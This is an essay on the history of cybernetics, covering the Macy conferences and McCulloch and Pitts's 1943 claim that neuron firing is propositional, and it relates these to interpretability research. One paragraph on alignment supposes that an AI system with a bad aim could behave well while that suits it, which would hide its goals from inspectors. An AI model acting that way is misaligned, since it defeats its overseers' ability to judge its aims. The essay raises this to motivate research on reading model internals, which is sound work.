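# How early cybernetics framed meaning in neural activity, and what AI alignment inherited

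## Background: the Macy conferences, neural networks and the idea of content

Cybernetics, a science of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, took shape in the United States in the 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name in the summer of 1947 from the Greek for a steersman, as Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, and used it as the title of a book in 1948. Its practitioners cared more about behaviour than about material. In a 1956 definition that appears in the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby focused on what a system does and left aside what it is. A steam engine with a governor, a ship's steering engine and a fielder running to catch a ball could therefore be described in the same way, since each corrects its behaviour using the results of what it has just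 done.

That correction is feedback. Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the meetings at which the field formed, defined it in 1953 as a change in a system's input caused by its own output. In negative feedback the change works against the deviation, so an engine running too fast gets less steam and slows down. Feedback bears on meaning because a self-correcting system needs information about how its last action turned out, and the energy of the returning signal hardly matters. McCulloch, in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, credited the engineer Julian Bigelow with seeing that a pilot has to learn the outcome of his last move, by whatever means. Information led the group on to signals, codes, computers and language. By then, McCulloch wrote in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, it had become clear that every signal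 had two aspects, one physical and the other "mental, formal, or logical". How the two fit together remained in dispute.

### The Macy conferences

In 1942 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American charity concerned mainly with medicine, held a meeting in New York. There the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth presented ideas about purposive behaviour that he had worked out with Wiener and Bigelow. McCulloch and Rosenblueth then persuaded Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the foundation's conferences, to hold a series that would bring these ideas to people who could use them. The first conference took place on 8 and 9 March 1946 and the tenth from 22 to 24 April 1953. All but the last met in New York, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series.

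The core group began with 21 members. It included the mathematicians Wiener and John von Neumann; the young logician Walter Pitts; the physiologists Rosenblueth and Rafael Lorente de Nó; the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson; the psychologist Heinrich Klüver; and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Guests were invited to particular meetings, among them Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who attended three. McCulloch, the chairman, wanted at least two people from every discipline, so that each speaker had one listener who knew the jargon. *Cybernetics* (Pias, 2004), a volume of essays and documents on the conferences, describes how he counted participants by profession and turned down requests to attend. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and Alan Turing declined his invitations in 1953. Wiener and von Neumann, whom later writers most often treat as the central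 figures, attended none of the last three meetings.

The organisers of the first conference built the comparison between brain and machine into the agenda by pairing talks. Von Neumann was to speak on digital computers and Lorente de Nó on the nervous system; Wiener was to discuss goal-seeking machines and Rosenblueth their counterparts in living things. Hayles (1994) argues in *Boundary Disputes* that scientists came to understand both people and machines as processors of information largely through these conferences. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the discussions into his own categories by topic. In his count, which the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces, the largest group by a clear margin, 17 of roughly 54 discussions, concerned whether a logic machine could model both the brain and the computer.

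### How much of the record survives

Nobody published transactions of the first five conferences. McCulloch remembered them as intolerable, with some participants leaving in tears. He wrote that the group had recorded some sessions but "nothing was printable". His papers at the American Philosophical Society include a 27-page file on the first meeting, catalogued as McCulloch (1946), *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1*. He also circulated a summary of the first three conferences. Mead took notes throughout, in a private shorthand that others cannot decipher.

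Participants' recollections of the first Macy meeting conflict. Wiener wrote that it consisted largely of instructional papers. McCulloch said that it had no papers, because others challenged and interrupted everyone who tried to speak. The surviving agenda supports Wiener's account of what was planned, but it cannot establish what happened.

The printed discussions of the sixth to ninth conferences are edited texts. Speakers could review their remarks before publication and, as McCulloch put it in a letter that Pias quotes, "delete the more objectionable phrases". The editors, Heinz von Foerster, Mead and Hans-Lukas Teuber, turned early shorthand notes into what reads as fluent talk. McCulloch also admitted that as chairman he deliberately gave the floor to people who disagreed, so those who understood and agreed left no trace in the transactions. The transactions therefore probably exaggerate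 how much the participants quarrelled. McCulloch's own list of agreed points probably makes them seem too harmonious, since he compiled it partly by watching faces.

Teuber thought the discussion at the tenth Macy conference so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone printed it. As a compromise, the volume published two years later contains only the papers.

We therefore know some of the most relevant disputes at second hand. In October 1947, for instance, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler clashed with McCulloch and Pitts over whether the brain works by continuous fields or discrete signals, but the proceedings of that meeting were not published. The American Society for Cybernetics based its account mostly on Dupuy and on Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). Heims, a physicist, contacted as many participants as he could, though most of them had died by the time he wrote the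 preface. He focused on the psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists rather than the engineers, biologists and mathematicians, so his book is a better guide to the social science at the conferences than to the argument about neurons.

### Vehicle, content and proposition

The American Society for Cybernetics says several of the Macy quarrels were between people interested in "vehicle" and people interested in "content". These labels come from a later commentator, but the distinction is useful, and McCulloch's remark about the two aspects of a signal comes close to it.

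A vehicle is a physical state that has a content. If the sentence "Paris is in France" is printed on a card, the ink is the vehicle, and its content is that Paris is in France. When someone reads the card aloud, the vehicle changes from ink to sound, but the content stays the same. McCulloch complained that engineers confused the two all the time. They would speak of a number in a computer's memory when they meant the magnetic state of some ferrites, which to him was like calling a gramophone disk Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. In a brain, the vehicle might be a spike, the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell sends when it fires. In an AI model, it is a set of numbers.

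That Paris is in France is also a proposition, something that a person can assert and that is either true or false. Paris by itself is a concept, one part of the proposition, and cannot be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. The host believes that Paris is in France. A contestant who has guessed "France" to win money wants it to be true. A third person might suppose it to see what would follow. All three have the same proposition in mind, but predicting what each will do next requires knowing which attitude they hold.

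In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers draws much the same distinctions and adds two points. An attitude can be active or dormant. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. Content also doesn't need to have the structure of a sentence. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong about where things are, although no part of it works as a subject or a verb.

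### Reading a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good enough. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, get most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of a text.

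A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and a layer's activations are the list of numbers its units produce. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. Chalmers maps his distinction between active and dormant attitudes onto this one, so that a judgement a network is making now would lie in its activations and a belief it holds but isn't using would lie in its weights.

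Programmers do not assign meanings to these numbers by hand, so if the numbers stand for anything, researchers have to discover what. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property off a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network they had trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could determine from the activations alone whether, say, a black piece was on the square e4.

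A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because a pattern of activations can correlate with the state of the board and play no part in choosing a move. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher needs to change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. When researchers changed the Othello network's activations from the pattern for a black piece on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network really represents the board.

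AI alignment is the field of research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, and to find out when they do not. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to a system's aims, since a system with a bad aim may act exactly like one with a good aim for as long as good behaviour serves both. Researchers therefore want to look inside the system. But a list of the concepts active in a model would not be enough. As Chalmers points out, the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. An inspector would need to know the whole proposition and also the system's attitude to it, because a system that believes a war has broken out may be doing useful work, while one that has the war as its goal is extremely dangerous. The safety case for reading a model's internals is therefore a case for reading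 its beliefs and goals, which are propositional attitudes.

### The question, and a standard for inheritance

All this assumes that neural activity, in a brain or a machine, has content. If it does, the content might come as one proposition per cell or one concept per direction in a space of activations, or it might belong only to large patterns with no natural parts. In 1943, three years before the first Macy conference, McCulloch and Pitts treated the firing of a neuron as equivalent to a proposition. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI models, now look for "features", units that each stand for one thing. The two ideas look alike, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that the newer one descends from the older.

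Similarity is poor evidence that one idea came from another, though. An idea counts as inherited here only if a citation or borrowed term links the later work to the earlier one, and the same assumption serves the same purpose in both arguments. Other similarities may still be worth studying, because two groups that make the same assumption independently can go wrong in the same way.

A citation alone would be too weak a test of inheritance, particularly for the 1943 paper, which Kay (2008), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, calls "often cited but seldom read". A shared term would be weak evidence too, because a word can stay in use after it has lost its original role. Hayles borrows the archaeological term "skeuomorph" for a design feature that has outlived its function, such as the imitation stitching moulded into her car's vinyl dashboard. She finds skeuomorphs in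 the history of cybernetics as well, where later writers kept older concepts such as homeostasis, an organism's tendency to keep itself in a stable state, mainly as allusions that lent authority to newer ideas. The "neural" in "neural network" could also be a skeuomorph.

Von Neumann's use of the 1943 paper shows that one condition can be met without another. By McCulloch's account, von Neumann taught the general theory of digital computers from it, and the algebraic theory of finite automata, abstract machines with a fixed number of states, grew out of that teaching. This links the paper to later work, but what was passed on was a way of calculating what a net of switches can do. Showing that von Neumann's students also adopted a view about the content of nerve impulses would require separate evidence, which McCulloch does not offer.

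Chalmers's project also meets both conditions, but it draws on different sources. He traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, and he quotes the problem Lewis set in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers replaces the physical facts about Karl with computational facts about a machine. He keeps the rest of the problem, including the assumption that such facts can yield facts about beliefs, desires and meanings. His project therefore inherits from the philosophy of the 1970s, and his interest in propositions does not by itself show that it also inherits from McCulloch and Pitts.

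## A neuron's firing as a proposition: the 1943 argument

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts wanted to calculate what any network of idealised nerve cells will do, and to design a network that behaves in a given way. They also wanted to explain how a brain can have ideas at all. The mathematics fills most of the paper. The explanation of ideas takes up a few sentences at the beginning and a few paragraphs at the end, and it depends on a theory that McCulloch had begun some twenty years earlier, which did not then involve nerve cells.

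### The psychon

McCulloch studied philosophy and psychology before he turned to medicine. *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It* (McCulloch, 1960) recounts that in 1923 he gave up an attempt at a logic of transitive verbs and set out to invent the smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". He wanted it to have four properties. First, it would be so simple that it either happened or did not. Second, it would happen only if its cause had happened, so that its occurrence implied the cause. Third, it would "propose" to later psychons that the cause had occurred. Fourth, psychons would combine into the equivalents of more complicated propositions about their causes. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) reports that McCulloch compared the psychon to the atom in chemistry and the gene in genetics, except that it was an event rather than a lasting object. Kay connects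 it with Leibniz's monads, indivisible units of perception, which offered McCulloch a way of uniting matter and form.

In 1929 it struck McCulloch that nerve impulses might be psychons. Physiologists had found that a neuron's response is all-or-none. A stimulus above the cell's threshold sets off an impulse, and a stronger stimulus does not set off a bigger one. The impulse therefore has the psychon's first property, and it has the second if the cell's connections stay fixed. The fourth looked attainable because many cells converge on the next one. But no recording from a nerve shows that an impulse has the third property, that of proposing something. McCulloch had included content in the definition of the psychon, and he attributed that content to the impulse when he identified the two.

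Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that the only records of this early work are McCulloch's own recollections, so the dates and details are uncertain. But McCulloch's letters show that he held the view while writing the paper. Around February 1943, he told the physiologist Ralph Lillie that neuronal activity stands to the outside world as a proposition stands to what it proposes, and that the all-or-none behaviour of neurons corresponds one to one with psychons.

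### The debt to Carnap and Russell

During the 1930s McCulloch tried to write a calculus for these events by attaching a time to each proposition. He later listed five obstacles, including closed loops of neurons, in which an event seemed to be its own ancestor, and his own confusion of material implication with strict implication. In material implication, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true, whatever p and q are about. Strict implication requires that p could not be true without q. A psychon that implies its cause needs something like strict implication, because two events can both happen without one being a report of the other.

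Pitts supplied the technique. When he met McCulloch, around the start of 1942, he was still in his teens. He had studied logic with Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago and was working on networks of neurons there with Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who wanted to give biology the kind of mathematical theory that physics had. Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin said that at twelve Pitts had spent three days in a library reading Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, then written to Russell about problems in it. Piccinini warns that some stories about Pitts are fictionalised.

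The symbols in the 1943 paper come from Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language* and from the *Principia*. McCulloch and Pitts cited only one other work, a logic textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and no physiologist. They needed these books for the logic of propositions, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" into complex ones whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. They plainly inherited this logic, since they cited it and used it for its usual purpose. But it is a logic of statements and gives no reason to think that a nerve impulse is one; that idea came from the psychon.

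### The five assumptions and the theorems

McCulloch and Pitts made five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
2. To excite a neuron, a fixed number of synapses, the junctions between cells, must be active within a very short period. The number does not depend on the cell's earlier activity or on where the synapses are.
3. The only significant delay in the nervous system is the delay at the synapse.
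4. An active inhibitory synapse absolutely prevents the cell from firing at that time.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

The third assumption let them divide time into equal steps, each one synaptic delay long, so that what happens at one step depends only on the step before. In modern notation, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence, cell i then obeys this law:

Neuron i fires at time t, written Nᵢ(t) = 1, if the weighted sum of its inputs from the previous time step, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Nⱼ(t − 1), is at least its threshold θᵢ and no inhibitor of the cell fired at t − 1. Otherwise, Nᵢ(t) = 0.

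Here wᵢⱼ is the number of excitatory synapses that cell j has on cell i, and θᵢ is the threshold of cell i. The sum counts the excitatory synapses that were active one step earlier. (The paper's proof requires the count to exceed the threshold, not just reach it, but this changes only how thresholds are numbered.) A cell with a threshold of 2 and one synapse from each of two inputs fires only if both inputs fired. If each input has two synapses, either input alone is enough.

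Theorem I concerns nets without "circles", meaning nets in which no path leads from a cell back to itself. For every cell in such a net, we can write down exactly when it fires in terms of earlier activity in the sensory cells. The proof first lists every set of excitatory inputs large enough to reach the cell's threshold. The cell fires if all the inputs in at least one of those sets were active and no inhibitor was. This describes the cell in terms of the cells one step back. The proof then replaces each of those cells with its own description, and repeats. Because the net has no circles, the process ends at the sensory cells.

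Theorem II goes in the opposite direction, from statements to nets. It starts with four small nets: one passes a signal on a step later, one fires if either of two inputs fired, one fires if both did, and one fires if the first did and the second did not. Engineers would now call the last three logic gates. For any statement built from these four operations, McCulloch and Pitts showed how to construct a net with a cell that fires exactly when the statement is true, apart from a fixed delay. Theorem III shows that no such net exists for a statement that would be true if every input were silent, since nothing would excite the final cell.

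McCulloch and Pitts knew that the fourth and fifth assumptions are false of real nervous systems. They argued that this does not affect the logic, because for every net that violates these assumptions, there is another that satisfies them and gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time.

Real brains also contain loops. A cell that excites itself keeps firing once something has started it, so its firing implies that its input was active at some time in the past, but not when. McCulloch regarded this as a theory of memory. The mathematics of loops is the weakest part of the paper. Piccinini finds it almost impenetrable and partly mistaken, and the logician Stephen Kleene, who thought he had found a counterexample, worked the subject out afresh in 1956. McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without proof, that a net with a tape attached could compute the same numbers as a Turing machine,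 the idealised calculator that Alan Turing had described in 1936. McCulloch later wrote as if they had proved this for nets without a tape, but those nets are less powerful than Turing machines, as he and Pitts had recognised in the paper.

### A sensation of heat from a touch of cold

McCulloch and Pitts worked through one psychological example. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat. If it stays there longer, the person feels only cold. They assumed a heat receptor, cell 1, and a cold receptor, cell 2. The activity of cell 3 "implies a sensation" of heat, and that of cell 4 a sensation of cold. Their conditions were:

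N3(t) = N1(t − 1) or [N2(t − 3) and not N2(t − 2)]

N4(t) = N2(t − 2) and N2(t − 1)

The heat cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The cold cell fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the previous two steps.

Two more cells are enough to build the net. Cell a repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. Cell b gets excitation from cell a and inhibition from the cold receptor, so it fires only when the receptor was active and has just stopped. The heat cell fires after either cell b or the heat receptor has fired, and the cold cell fires after cell a and the cold receptor have fired together. Suppose that the heat receptor stays silent throughout and that the cold receptor is silent before step 1:

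| Step | Brief touch: cold receptor (N2) | Brief touch: heat cell (N3) | Brief touch: cold cell (N4) | Longer touch: cold receptor (N2) | Longer touch: heat cell (N3) | Longer touch: cold cell (N4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | silent | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| 2 | silent | silent | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| 3 | silent | silent | silent | fires | silent | fires |
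| 4 | silent | fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| 5 | silent | silent | silent | fires | silent | fires |

A brief touch gives heat at step 4 and no cold. A longer touch gives cold from step 3 onwards and no heat while the touch lasts. When it ends, however, the formula as printed gives a single pulse of heat, because its second condition holds whenever the cold receptor stops, no matter how long it had been active. Adding "and not N2(t − 4)" to that condition would remove the pulse, and Theorem II guarantees that a net exists for the corrected formula too.

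McCulloch and Pitts concluded that the match between perception and the outside world depends on the structure of the net between them. They didn't present their net as the real mechanism, and noted that different nets could produce the same illusion under other assumptions about the receptors. But their example shows that a few all-or-none cells could turn a cold stimulus into the signal that normally follows a warm one.

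"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" does not show why cell 3's firing is a sensation of heat. McCulloch and Pitts assigned heat to cell 3 and cold to cell 4, and swapping the two names would leave every formula and connection unchanged. If a cell's firing means whatever causes it, then cell 3's firing is correct even during the illusion, when a brief cold touch feels hot, and it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong.

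### From "may be represented" to "inherently propositional"

Near the beginning of the paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the all-or-none law guarantees that the activity of any neuron "may be represented as a proposition". In the last section they made the stronger claim that this activity is "inherently propositional", and from this they concluded that all mental events have an "intentional" character, meaning that they are about something.

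The modest claim is true of neurons, as it is of anything with two states. A door is either open or shut, so the statement "the door is open" can represent its state, though nobody would say that an open door asserts something. Two doors along a corridor follow the logic of "and", since a visitor can get through only if both are open.

The argument moves between two different propositions, and the move is easy to miss. The first, written N3(t) in the paper's notation, is a scientist's statement that cell 3 fires at time t. The second is the one that the cell itself supposedly puts forward about its adequate stimulus, the condition that suffices to make it fire. Theorem I proves that the scientist's statement is true exactly when a certain statement about earlier inputs is true. Getting from there to content requires a further assumption, that a firing cell means whatever its firing is equivalent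 to. None of the theorems shows this, and McCulloch and Pitts gave no argument for it. They wrote only that one of them had arrived at the idea years before "by considerations impertinent to this argument".

McCulloch came closer to giving a reason in a letter of June 1942 to Frank Fremont-Smith, which Piccinini quotes. A stimulus triggers an impulse, but the energy comes from the cell's own metabolism. The size of the response therefore reflects nothing about the stimulus except that it occurred, and McCulloch thought this gave the response the same relation to its cause that a proposition has to what it proposes. This explains why an impulse is abstract, since it leaves out nearly everything about its cause. But McCulloch applied the argument to "neuronal and all other reactions" of this kind, which include the twitch of a muscle fibre, also triggered by a stimulus and powered by the organism's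 own energy. If the twitch is a proposition too, being a proposition cannot be what makes nervous activity mental.

Piccinini's criticism concerns the same gap. On his reading, McCulloch and Pitts first simplified neurons until they could map logical inferences onto neural events, then assumed that each impulse has a propositional content that directly explains mental processes. They seem to have thought that the first step justified the second, which Piccinini calls "dubious at best". He adds that McCulloch never explicitly posed, let alone solved, the problem of how a mental state comes to have content. Explicit discussion of that problem in the literature on computational theories of mind began only in the late 1960s.

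Some philosophers now reject even the conclusion. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan holds that content is not an essential property of a mental or neural state, and that the same kind of state might have had different content or none. If she is right, no neural activity is inherently propositional, even if it follows the laws of logic.

### The three premises of 1943

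Three premises take the argument from impulses to ideas:

1. Content comes in discrete units. For McCulloch and Pitts the unit was the activity of a single neuron, and they held that a psychon could be nothing smaller.
2. A unit's content is what makes it fire. They called a neuron's response "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus".
3. Physical relations among units match logical relations among contents. If a cell fires only when two others have fired, its content is the conjunction of theirs.

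Someone could accept some of these premises without accepting them all. They could agree that content comes in units but deny that a unit's content is whatever triggers it, or accept both of those claims and doubt that wiring amounts to logic.

The evidence for the first premise was the all-or-none law, which shows that a nerve impulse is discrete. Whether its content is also discrete is a separate question, which Rashevsky's group had already answered differently. Rashevsky accepted the law and, like most physiologists of the time, took it to mean that the important variable was the frequency of impulses. His models used continuous quantities and differential equations, as did Pitts's before he met McCulloch. If frequency is the important variable, a single impulse need not have content of its own, just as one click of a Geiger counter does not give the level of radiation.

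The method of Theorem I creates a problem for the second premise. Substituting one description for another produces several true accounts of when an inner cell fires. During the illusion, cell 3 fires because cell b has just fired, because the cold receptor was active three steps ago and then stopped, and because something cold briefly touched the skin. The premise gives no way to choose which of these causes is the content of the firing.

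Learning makes the difficulty worse because it changes a cell's adequate stimulus. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a connection with no initial effect starts to work once it has been active at the same time as the cell it leads to. Suppose that cell R responds to food, through cell F, and that cell B, which responds to a bell, has a dormant connection to R. After food and bell have occurred together, the bell alone makes R fire. On the second premise, R's firing used to mean "food" and now means "food or bell".

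The authors showed that a net with fixed connections and a loop behaves in the same way. With the cells relettered, their formula is:

R(t) = F(t − 1) or [B(t − 1) and, at some earlier time x, B(x) and F(x)]

This statement is true both before and after the learning. If it gives R's content, that content has never changed and has always included a clause about whether bell and food once occurred together. The behaviour is the same whether or not R's content changed, so we cannot tell from behaviour which account is right. McCulloch and Pitts wanted the equivalence to show that learning does not upset the logic, and it does show that, but it does not establish what R means. They also wrote that no theory or observation keeps its reference to the facts if the net is altered, and gave hallucinations and delusions as evidence. But learning also alters the net, and people usually know more afterwards.

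### Wiring and logic

The theorems prove that statements and nets correspond, so they seem to prove the third premise and make it look like the strongest. But the correspondence is not one to one. McCulloch and Pitts observed that an indefinite number of differently connected nets realise any given expression.

This matters if the contents belong to individual cells. Take the statement "p, and either q or r". One net has a cell for "q or r" and combines its output with a delayed signal for p. Another has a cell for "p and q" and a cell for "p and r", and fires if either of them did. The two nets give the same output for every input, in the same number of steps. Yet by the 1943 premises they contain different ideas, since no cell in the second net stands for "q or r". One could therefore know everything a system does without knowing which ideas it has. McCulloch and Pitts accepted something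 close to this when they told psychiatrists that nobody can infer a unique net from a patient's behaviour, even though only one net exists.

A deeper objection is that even complete knowledge of the wiring doesn't fix the logic. Take the cell with two inputs and a threshold of 2, and read its behaviour twice, first with firing as "true" and then with silence as "true":

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Cell | Firing means true | Silence means true |
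|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| silent | fires | silent | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| fires | silent | silent | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| fires | fires | fires | true, true: true | false, false: false |

The cell computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second, although its connections are the same. Likewise, the OR cell becomes an AND cell, and the cell that fires for "1 and not 2" computes "if 2, then 1". Of the small nets, only the one that passes a signal on computes the same thing on both readings.

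*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate that puts out a high voltage only if both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high means true and OR if low means true, and neither reading fits the physics better. The engineer Ralph Slutz had given essentially the same example in about 1950. The paper also applies the point to simple two-input McCulloch-Pitts neurons.

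Some functions avoid this ambiguity because they stay the same when true and false are swapped. Logicians call them self-dual. For example, a cell with three equal inputs and a threshold of 2 computes "at least two of the three" on either reading. But such functions are rare. The formula that Fresco and colleagues use gives 4 self-dual functions out of the 16 possible for two inputs, and only 65,536 out of more than four billion for five inputs. These counts weight every possible function equally, and evolution presumably did not produce them all equally often, so they do not give the proportion of ambiguous cells in a brain. They do show that ambiguity would be normal unless something about brains prevented it.

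McCulloch and Pitts could reply that they connected assertion with a neuron's reaction, so a cell asserts something by firing, and its silence merely counts as false. This removes the ambiguity but relies on the second premise, so the third premise cannot serve as independent evidence that neurons have content. The wiring amounts to one logic rather than another only after one has decided that firing asserts something.

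Philosophers disagree about what else could settle the matter. Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. His example is a device that moves an arm in response to two sensors. At high input voltages, one active sensor is enough to move the arm, while at low voltages both must be active. He would call the device an OR gate in the first setting and an AND gate in the second, depending on what its voltages represent. Egan replies, in Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that only causes are involved. She thinks that specifying how the device behaves at each voltage settles what it computes, so there is no need to mention content.

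Neither Shagrir's view nor Egan's supports the 1943 argument. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to get from the logic to the content, but if Shagrir is right, a theorist has to know the content before naming the logic. If Egan is right, the causal description is already complete without content. Fresco and colleagues recommend the more practical approach of looking beyond the cell at its neighbours and at what the organism does with the signal. They also suspect that brains take advantage of the ambiguity by using one structure for several tasks, in which case a cell might not have a single content.

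### The authors' caveats and their later readers

McCulloch and Pitts said that fixed nets could stand in for nets that learn, but added that neither of them took the formal equivalence for "a factual explanation". They believed that real learning involves lasting changes, and that a neuron's short-term changes in responsiveness depend on continuous electrical and chemical variables. McCulloch told Lillie that they had deliberately left out the irregular behaviour of neurons, and that it belonged to a theory of error rather than a theory of knowledge.

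McCulloch and Pitts also argued that there are limits to what a brain can know. If a cell fires for either of two inputs, its firing doesn't show which one it received. The present state of a net therefore determines its next state but not its previous one, and brain activity never fully determines which sensory signals caused it. They regarded this ignorance as the counterpart of the abstraction that makes knowledge useful.

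Abraham strongly emphasises such caveats. She reads the nets as hypothetical constructions like those of Rashevsky, who defended idealised cells by noting that physicists study ideal fluids and material points that do not exist in nature. In her view, McCulloch and Pitts offered possible and useful networks and did not claim to describe known ones.

That defence of the nets is fair, but it does not extend to the claim about content. The warning about "factual explanation" comes in a passage on learning and on temporary changes in a neuron's responsiveness. In the paragraph before it, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" reports without any such warning that McCulloch had come to think of a neuron's response as "factually equivalent" to a proposition. The caution is gone by the end of the paper, which follows a remark on how feedback produces purposive behaviour with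 the claim that both the formal and the purposive sides of mental life are "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology". A hypothetical net can show that a mechanism for some ability is possible, but not that the activity of actual neurons is inherently propositional.

Kay also treats the nets as idealisations, calling them "poetic distillations", but she is more interested in the ambition behind them. She identifies three leaps in the paper: that mind and ideas are a proper object of quantitative study, that binary logic is the way to understand them, and that the brain's individual neurons embody this logic. In the resulting picture, she says, mind is "non-localized" and emerges from the interactions of many neurons. This fits the paper's account of reasoning, which takes a whole net, but fits the psychon less well, because McCulloch and Pitts placed that complete unit of meaning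 in one cell.

Neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory, according to Piccinini, and McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later laboratory work. It appealed instead to mathematicians and engineers such as Wiener and von Neumann, who liked its tools and the prospect of building intelligent machines. Many mathematically minded neuroscientists soon returned to differential equations. They continued to describe what neurons do as computation, but most of their models no longer treat an impulse as a proposition.

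## Discrete signals, continuous processes and whole patterns: the Macy disputes

McCulloch and Pitts had argued that because neural impulses are discrete, their contents are too. When McCulloch presented their nets at the first Macy conference, in March 1946, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard commented that the brain's operations are much more analogue than digital. Gerard still thought so in 1950, when he opened the seventh conference with *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the debate that followed frustrated many participants, and Gregory Bateson asked them to clarify what "analogue" and "digital" meant.

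### Digital and analogue

Under the definition McCulloch recorded in 1953, a computer is analogue if the size of a continuous quantity, such as a voltage or a length, is proportional to a number in the computation. It is digital if its parts have at least two stable states, separated by unstable regions, and the arrangement of those states represents the number. Measuring a circle's circumference and diameter is an analogue way to estimate pi and gives perhaps six digits, while an abacus, which is digital, can give any number of them.

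McCulloch gave the example of pi in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, a talk at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California, in September 1948. Gerard, Köhler and von Neumann were there too, and they argued over much the same questions as at the Macy conferences, but this time the discussion was published.

A living body uses both discrete and continuous processes, often in one loop. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, his paper for the symposium, von Neumann gave the control of blood pressure as an example. A nerve signals the pressure in impulses, and further impulses make muscles contract. The contraction changes the flow of blood, which is a continuous quantity, and the nerve then signals the new pressure. Even a single neuron is not purely digital, since a stimulus too weak to trigger an impulse still produces a graded response. Von Neumann replied that relays and vacuum tubes,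 the standard switches of the time, are not purely digital either. He proposed calling a part all-or-none if it works that way in normal use.

Von Neumann's account of how a nerve reports pressure is more awkward for the 1943 argument, because it gives figures for Rashevsky's point that frequency is what matters. He said such a nerve might fire every 8 milliseconds under high pressure, or 125 times a second, and every 14 milliseconds under a lower pressure, or 71 times a second. If one impulse goes missing, the reading hardly changes. A defender of the 1943 paper could say that each impulse still expresses the proposition that the pressure was enough to fire the cell again. But the whole run of impulses, rather than any single one, would then express the proposition that the pressure is high.

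McCulloch classed sense organs and muscles as analogue, and accepted that the eye and the ear signal intensity through the frequency of impulses. He still held that the nervous system between the sense organs and the muscles is a digital machine.

### The amount of information

McCulloch's reason, given in 1953, was that nervous components could not normally handle the amount of information passing through them unless they acted discretely. He had given figures at the Hixon Symposium. In any millisecond a nerve fibre either carries an impulse or does not, so a nerve of a thousand fibres can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, and specifying one takes a thousand yes-or-no decisions. The muscle at the end of the nerve can only add up the pulls. It therefore has about a thousand possible tensions, or roughly 2¹⁰, so ten decisions are enough to specify one. By this measure, 99 per cent of the information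 disappears between nerve and muscle. McCulloch thought that an epileptic seizure destroys information in a similar way, because most neurons in an area start doing the same thing.

But the muscle loses information because it adds its inputs together, and it would do so whether or not tension were continuous. Von Neumann put the noise in electrical analogue devices at about one part in a hundred. Specifying a thousand separate voltages to that precision would take more than 6,000 yes-or-no decisions, compared with 1,000 for a thousand on-off fibres. Discrete signals have the advantage in long chains of operations, because every analogue step adds a little noise, whereas a relay, as McCulloch noted, sharpens the signal each time it repeats it. That is a good reason to expect on-off signals in something as large as a brain, but it concerns the physical form of the signals rather than their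 meaning. And because the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states are states of the whole nerve, the calculation doesn't assign a meaning to any single fibre.

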